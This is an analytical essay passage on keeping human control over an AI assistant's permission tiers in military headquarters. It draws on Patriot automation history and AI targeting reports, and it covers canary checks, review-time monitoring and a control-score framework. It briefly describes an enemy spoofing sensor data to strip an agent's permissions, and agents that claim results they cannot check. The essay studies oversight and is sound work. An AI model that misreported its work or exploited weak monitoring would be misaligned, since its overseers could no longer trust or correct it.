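Risk-adaptive approval requires human approval only for actions that a program rates as risky. In controlled tests, a research system called RTBAS stopped every targeted attack with a 2% loss of usefulness. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted this approach, though Claude Code's auto mode comes close. The approach also gives the assistant permission to act alone, since low-risk items go out unread. But the program rates each item anew, so a route change rated low-risk on Monday can require approval on Tuesday, after the road has come under fire.

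Fewer prompts don't always mean wider permissions. Users once clicked through most browser warnings about insecure websites. Researchers responded by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic, and compliance improved. Similarly, a program that blocks a message to the wrong brigade saves the duty officer a prompt without widening the assistant's permissions.

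### Patriot's automatic mode

The closest military precedent is the US Army's Patriot air defense missile system. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The first mode corresponds to the stage tier, and the second to the send tier with a chance to cancel.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the automatic mode spread. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. The mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and the radar picture is much harder to read. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic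 mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. The Army was pleased with the system and kept relying on automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but he says it had no effect.

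By 2002, official guidance named automatic engagement as Patriot's default mode, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Crews had been told to avoid that mode 18 years earlier.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated and judged the missile defense a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas, at least eight engagements succeeded, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that a "largely automatic" protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace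 crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The mode was one of several causes. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, and some batteries had weak communication links even to their own battalion headquarters. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified aircraft. The Army had trained its crews to trust the software, so requiring their approval didn't help. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

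Three of the four changes in the invented division also happened with Patriot, though far more slowly: an exception was made under pressure, it grew into a standing permission, and the expertise behind the review was cut. But the Army had a much better reason to widen the permission than most headquarters would, because a crew facing a ballistic missile often has no time to approve anything.

### Aegis and the Navy's habits

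The Navy's Aegis weapon system has comparable modes, including one that fires without human action. CSET finds that the Navy has nevertheless favored human decisions in its staffing, doctrine and training. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warns that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning.

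Two forces can therefore have nearly the same permissions and use them differently for decades. This suggests that an available send tier need not become the normal one. A headquarters could, for example, send missile warnings automatically and still have people release convoy orders.

The Navy's approach, which leaves more to human judgment, has also failed. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that the Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Both services have had too few accidents, and conditions at sea and on land differ too much, for the comparison to show which had the safer policy.

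### Seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on an AI system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, and that its information systems are only tools for those analysts.

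The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but the two statements could both be accurate, since the military described what its rules require and the officer described what he did. If so, Lavender was at the stage tier under the rules but close to the send tier in practice.

American targeting has also sped up. A War on the Rocks commentary reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That average of one every 86 seconds is little evidence of how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review at once. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, the work would take about seven people reading around the clock. A rate of 5,000 a day, which the commentary also cites, would take about 35. A large command could assign that many, so the software's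 pace alone doesn't make careful review impossible, though cutting the number of reviewers might.

Officials say the human role hasn't changed. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the steps before them. The department can therefore let software do more at every earlier step and still keep its promise.

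On September 16, 2026, witnesses raised this problem before the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004, when an Army squad leader met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

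Other witnesses complicated the argument about speed. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said a system's degree of autonomy matters less by itself than how the system fails in a given environment and whether anyone can audit it afterward. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that AI can also help verify intelligence. He added that if commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people set. Such a decision resembles a standing approval and deserves at least as much scrutiny as the final click to approve.

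The reported testimony contains arguments and examples but no measured review times. It also concerns strikes, where a mistake can kill people immediately. A headquarters has less reason to fear a hasty route change, so it may be quicker to allow one.

### Whether permissions only ever widen

The thirty-day example suggests that permissions are easier to widen than to narrow. The time saved by a wider permission is visible every day, while the failures it causes are rare and show up late. Suppose the assistant sends 40 items a day that an officer used to read for three minutes each, and one in 1,000 does serious harm. The staff saves two hours a day. If divisions reviewed the change on day 10, 67% would have had no serious failure and would see only the benefit. Even after thirty days, 30% would have had none.

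It can also take a long time for the people who set the permissions to learn about a failure. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 168 people. US investigators said American forces were probably responsible. By the September hearing, more than six months later, the Pentagon had not released its findings, and it wasn't publicly known whether AI had played any part in choosing the target.

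The staff who would collect such evidence can be cut. According to Military Times, a Defense Department inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned staff in its program to reduce civilian harm, ended funding for the program's data platform and let its senior steering committee stop meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved, which current law doesn't specifically require.

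Permissions can also narrow, and Patriot is the clearest case. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and an interceptor hit the F-18.

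An improvised limit can fail in the same way in a headquarters. If the staff responds to a bad order by pausing the assistant's outbox but leaves its standing approvals in force, everything in the outbox goes out when somebody restarts it.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, next barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Missile attacks often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that permissions only ever widen.

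It may matter who imposed the restrictions. The Air Force had aircraft in the sky and authority over the Patriot batteries, so it could stop the mistake that endangered it. The Army, which owned Patriot, made milder changes: it added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's identifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training. A brigade that receives a wrong order from its division's assistant bears the risk but usually has no say over the division's software.

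Suppliers can also try to narrow what an assistant may do, but their limits bind a customer only while it has no alternative supplier. Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon could use Claude, and the dispute went to court. War on the Rocks reports that on May 1, 2026, after the dispute, the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorized to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Anthropic's limits concerned kinds of use, not permission tiers, but a division whose assistant suddenly asked more questions might also look for a different assistant.

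Permissions can therefore be narrowed, but in the Patriot case it took the loss of two aircraft, and few errors in staff work are as obvious. If a wrong entry in the movement table makes a convoy four hours late, the delay looks much like one caused by mud.

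## How tiers might be kept in force

A headquarters could review permissions routinely rather than wait for an obvious failure before narrowing them, because such a failure may not come for a long time. The clearest military example is Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army. In October 2026 its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference in Washington that a governance board decides, task by task, whether an AI agent may work without human review, as Ceder reported in Military Times. He said people check the agents' work every day, and for now all of it has a human in the loop.

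### How Army Cyber Command qualifies an agent

In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, to build and train the agents. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes the steps. Each agent gets a work role, such as data engineer, and a job qualification record. After training, it goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, people correct it and it retrains. The agents practice in a sandbox before moving to the Army's live network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

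Most of these roles belong to network specialists, so the comparison with a division staff is loose. But DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* also mentions help with writing situation reports, which is ordinary staff work. Eubank said in the August article that the command had deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. Avoiding them may also make permissions easier to manage, because a command that trains its own agents has more control over when they change.

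The command has not published the board's criteria or the agents' error rates, and it isn't publicly known whether the board has ever withdrawn a permission. Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point" and that one had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. A daily meeting is too short to check that much work line by line, so the checks presumably cover a sample or only the results.

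MeriTalk (2026) reported that the command gradually expands the agents' autonomy as they show what they can do, and Eubank spoke of reducing the guardrails over time. Retraining was the only response to poor work he described. The same command is seeking an offensive cyber tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight," according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), so its caution may not extend to everything it builds.

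### What a promotion rule needs

A promotion moves an assistant to a higher tier for one kind of work. A sound rule for promotion would specify the task, the conditions in which people tested the assistant, the number of trials and the consequences of an error. The task matters because evidence that an agent analyzes well is not evidence that it can safely act alone, as Shajari notes of trading agents.

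*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design for civilian software, handles each skill separately. The agent cannot promote itself, and each promotion needs evidence of competence and a recorded human decision. Eubank's board seems to supply the human decision, and the officer who would certify the technology in Nichols's proposed trial units might do the same.

The number of trials matters because a short clean record proves little. Suppose the assistant has staged 300 drone requests and nobody has found a fault in any of them. If its true fault rate is *p* and the faults are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

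(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

So the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%. A higher rate would produce a record this good less than one time in twenty.

| Trials without a fault | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound holds only for conditions like those tested. If 270 of the 300 requests came on quiet days and 30 during heavy shelling, the bound for shelling is about 9.5%. If no trial included a false report planted by an enemy, the record gives no bound for that case.

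It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a fault. If reviewers catch only 30% of faults, a clean record of 300 puts the bound at about 3.3%. If they catch only 5%, the refusal rate that Anthropic measured late in its testers' sessions, the bound is about 20%. Ordinary approvals are therefore weak evidence for promotion. Better evidence would come from having someone who didn't approve the requests check them again the next day, when the staff knows what each drone found.

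Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. An assistant that sends 40 items a day at that rate makes a mistake about every two and a half days. A headquarters could tolerate that if the mistake wastes a drone flight, but not if it sends a convoy into another unit's column. Zheng and colleagues define an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organization is willing to accept for it, so a commander has to be ready to answer for those mistakes before approving the promotion.

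An invented rule for the drone request in the bridge example might look like this:

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Task | Requests for one flight of up to an hour, by a drone with no other job |
| Conditions tested | Day and night, in quiet and under shelling, with a working network |
| Trials | 300 staged requests in a row without a serious fault, each rechecked the next day |
| Cost of an error | One wasted flight and up to an hour without that drone |
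| Decision | The operations officer signs the promotion |
| End | Any serious fault, any new version of the model, or 60 days |

At ten requests a night, the assistant would need 30 nights to qualify. If its model were replaced soon afterward under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, the count would start again. Retraining raises the same problem at Army Cyber Command, because an agent that retrains after a mistake may no longer be the one the earlier record describes.

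### When an assistant should lose a permission

In *The Digital Apprentice*, demotion is automatic when quality drops, while promotion needs a person's approval. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also ties each level to test scores for a class of task, and an agent loses the level if a model upgrade lowers its scores. Shajari accepts that demotion may need to be faster than promotion, since an unsafe permission can do harm while people gather evidence about it.

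A demotion rule can also be too strict. Suppose the assistant's true fault rate is 0.5%, half the rate the invented rule tolerates. At ten requests a night, it would make a serious fault and lose the permission after about 20 nights on average. Regaining it would take another 300 clean requests in a row, or about 70 nights on average at that fault rate. The assistant would therefore spend less than a quarter of its time at the send tier. A commander might accept this for convoy orders. For drone requests, it would make more sense to investigate a single fault and demote the assistant only if the cause is likely to recur.

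Rapid switching is dangerous too, because a duty officer might believe the assistant is sending items when they are waiting for approval. Shajari suggests a cool-down period between changes, or a higher bar for regaining authority than for keeping it. A headquarters should also announce each demotion on the approval screen and at the shift handover.

### Keeping the reviewer's attention

A demotion rule relies on people noticing faults, so the quality of their review must also be protected. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), collects remedies from research on automation and human attention. It reports no new experiment and does not discuss military staffs.

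The simplest safeguard is an expiry time. A permission to stage convoy changes could end with the shift, as it does in the sample policy, so that somebody has to decide to renew it. This fails when officers renew it routinely as an item on the handover checklist, as they did in the invented division. Requiring a fresh reason each time and a different officer's signature would both help. The permission should also expire at a predictable hour when the next officer is at the desk, because officers will probably rush to extend one that ends halfway through an emergency.

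A headquarters could also limit the number of items one person approves. If a careful check takes three minutes, a limit of 15 an hour leaves the duty officer a quarter of the time for other work. But if 25 items arrive in that hour, another reviewer has to take the other ten. Otherwise they wait, which may delay a convoy order, or software releases them, which moves them to the send tier. Officers may also stay under the limit by approving items in bundles, such as 40 crossing times with one button. The right limit is uncertain because nobody seems to have measured how many items a watch officer can review carefully.

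Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and shared shifts for high-stakes oversight. These measures don't rely on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so they still work when the reviewer is too tired to notice a problem. But they require enough people, and a division that has lent its second night reviewer to a brigade can't order the remaining one to rest.

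### Planted errors

A more direct check is to plant known errors among the staged items and see whether the officer rejects them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that an officer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command worked in much the same way.

A few planted errors give only a very rough estimate of one officer's catch rate. If the officer catches two out of four in a shift, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. With 20 caught out of 40 over several weeks, the range narrows to about 34% to 66%. That is enough to show that the night shift as a whole needs help, but judging one person this way would take a long time.

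The surrounding program has to block every planted error after approval, so that an officer who approves a false crossing time can't put it into the live movement table. The officer should then learn of the error at once, before telling anyone else the false time. Planted errors also have to resemble those the assistant makes. If all of them are misspelled road names, officers will learn to check spelling and may still miss a route over a culvert that can't carry the trucks.

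Staff can use the same method to test the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarizing a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits the failure. Headquarters staff could temporarily block the assistant's access to the table of road bookings and ask whether a road is free. An assistant that answers "yes" without being able to check the table should not be allowed to send convoy orders.

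### Delays, review times and rejections

A short delay before sending may not give people enough time to cancel a message, even if somebody is watching. With a two-minute hold, an officer who needs three minutes to check an order can't finish in time. People could still stop a message when a mistake is reported immediately, for example if the engineers call back to say they named the wrong bridge. A longer hold lets people catch more mistakes but also delays every correct message.

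Measures of review time and rejection rate cost the officer no extra time, because the software can record them in the background. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Complex items take no longer to review than simple ones.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

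Each sign also has an innocent explanation, such as a better assistant or an officer who has learned where to look. A single shift gives too few rejections to judge by. In the invented shift of 240 items, a fresh officer would reject about four faulty items and a tired one about one or two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Planted errors help because the staff knows how many there were.

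Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that its data can end up in performance evaluations. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. An officer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave an order open on the screen while answering the telephone, and one who needs to show a few rejections can refuse harmless items. The figures would be more reliable if a headquarters used them to set staffing and the assistant's permissions and kept them out of officers' evaluations.

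Poor review may also make the assistant worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers train a system on human approvals, and tired reviewers reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Army Cyber Command retrains its agents when people find mistakes. If they miss a mistake, the agent isn't corrected, and its record looks better than it should.

### A score that combines six measures

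Those safeguards are separate, and an officer would have to judge their combined effect. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) tries to combine such evidence into one number. It proposes the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, which would measure human control continuously and cut an agent's permissions as control weakens. The framework's central measure, the Control Quality Score, combines six components, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

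| Component | How the framework computes it | What it might mean for a staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant and what the agent understood | Whether "reroute the convoy" allowed the use of a shared road |
| Correction | The change in behavior divided by the change the operator wanted, compared with a target | Told to move ten convoys off a road, the assistant moves four, for a ratio of 0.4 |
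| Agreement | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's, relative to a maximum | The assistant is 90% sure that the bridge is down, and the officer is 40% sure |
| Irreversibility | The share of a budget for irreversible actions that remains | Every order sent uses up some of the commander's budget |
| Synchronization | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's summary, relative to a maximum | The officer last confirmed the summary at 0200 |
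| Coherence | The share of a group of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders | Nine of ten assistants respond correctly, for a score of 0.9 |

The score at time *t* is the lowest of the six:

*CQS*(*t*) = min(*n*₁(*t*), *n*₂(*t*), *n*₃(*t*), *n*₄(*t*), *n*₅(*t*), *n*₆(*t*))

Taking the minimum stops a good result from hiding a bad one. The simulated policy in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the weighted sum 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the highest possible risk scores 0.6, while an agent that scores 0.7 for both trust and stability and faces no risk gets only 0.56. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated, and a headquarters that adopted them could give more authority to the agent in the riskier situation.

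Sahoo divides the score into five levels. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. Sahoo's worked example is about drones, so the last column below shows only one way to apply the levels to a staff.

| Score | What the framework allows | Possible equivalent for a staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Everything in the written policy |
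| 0.6 to 0.8 | The same, with more checkpoints and tests | The same tiers, with more checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only | Sends items that are easy to cancel and stages the rest |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Explicit authorization for each action | Stages everything |
| Below 0.2 | A preset safe behavior and no autonomous action | Reads and drafts on request |

In the example, eight drones watch a river crossing, and the score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a target. Three of them accept it, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The lowest component is now 0.58, so the drones may take only reversible actions. The commander resets the affected drone's beliefs and has it rebuild them from approved sources. After 45 minutes the score is back up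 to 0.86.

The scenario is invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration. Small choices change the result. Sahoo scores the drones' response to the correction as 0.67 by dividing 0.4 by a target of 0.6, but the opening score implies a target of 1, which would make the response 0.4 and put the drones at the edge of the next level down. It is also hard to see how anyone would measure the gap between what an officer meant and what an assistant understood.

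The recovery to 0.86 is also not fully explained. The irreversibility component had fallen to 0.71, and because it counts everything used since the mission began, it can't rise unless the commander adds to the budget. Commanders can do that under the framework, but the scenario includes no such addition. In a headquarters, this component would fall all night as the assistant sent orders, even if every order was correct.

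### Losing the assistant on the busiest night

The main objection to such a score is that it would restrict the assistant when the staff needs it most. Suppose the synchronization component reaches zero after 30 minutes without a confirmed summary. If a duty officer spends 13 minutes on the telephone, the score falls to 0.57, and the assistant may send only items that are easy to cancel. After 19 minutes the score is 0.37, and every action needs approval from an officer who didn't have time to confirm a summary. The extra approvals leave less time for the next summary, so the score may stay low.

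An enemy could deliberately make a system lose its permissions, without attacking it directly, by feeding it false data that lowers its score. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and proposes varying the thresholds at random within approved limits and keeping them secret. That would make the attack harder to plan, but the duty officer would also find it harder to predict when the assistant will stop sending.

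Under Sahoo's framework, strain on the staff would narrow an agent's permissions, but the Army is considering an approach that might widen them. After a wargame about a cyber war in the Pacific, Eubank said his staff should work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

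Both ideas can be partly right, since an attack makes delay more harmful but may also make the assistant less accurate. A commander can accept more risk in wartime, but doing so doesn't improve the assistant's work or show that anyone is checking it.

One reply to the objection is that a busy night is also when people miss the most mistakes. That is a good reason to withdraw permissions that depend on somebody watching, such as permission to send a drone request that an officer is supposed to cancel if it is wrong. It is a much weaker reason to stop a fuel report that software checks against the stock records, because the report's safety never depended on the officer's attention. The synchronization component should therefore affect only the permissions that rely on supervision.

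Moving the assistant down from sending to staging keeps most of its value, but moving it down to drafting means staff must do the typing again, which could create a backlog within the hour. A program might therefore leave staging in place during a busy period unless it finds evidence that the assistant itself is unreliable, such as corrections it ignored.

When the score falls, a headquarters could also bring in another person before it removes a permission. At Sahoo's 0.6 to 0.8 level, the commander gets more checkpoints and tests, which add work when there is least time for it. Sahoo lists the load on operators as a limitation and suggests looking into AI that handles routine monitoring. Waking the operations officer might be simpler. As a second reviewer, the officer could confirm the summary and take part of the queue, which would raise the score and shorten the wait. If nobody is available,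 the assistant could still send the few messages that the commander approved in advance, such as the halt order.

None of these replies helps if a failed network or a serious fault forces the assistant to stop altogether. The staff then needs to know how to work without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI, mainly to keep the knowledge they need to judge its output. A division could run one night shift a month by hand, with its own map, telephones and movement table.

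Even with practice, people won't match the assistant's output. If a person takes 27 minutes to write, check and enter each order (an invented figure), 25 orders an hour would occupy about 12 people. A staff working by hand would have to leave some work undone, and it can use rehearsals to decide what. It might keep issuing convoy orders and warnings to brigades, send fuel figures by telephone and postpone most routine summaries until morning. If the staff has never tried this, the operations officer will find it very hard to move a faulty assistant to a lower tier at 0200, even if the rules call for it.
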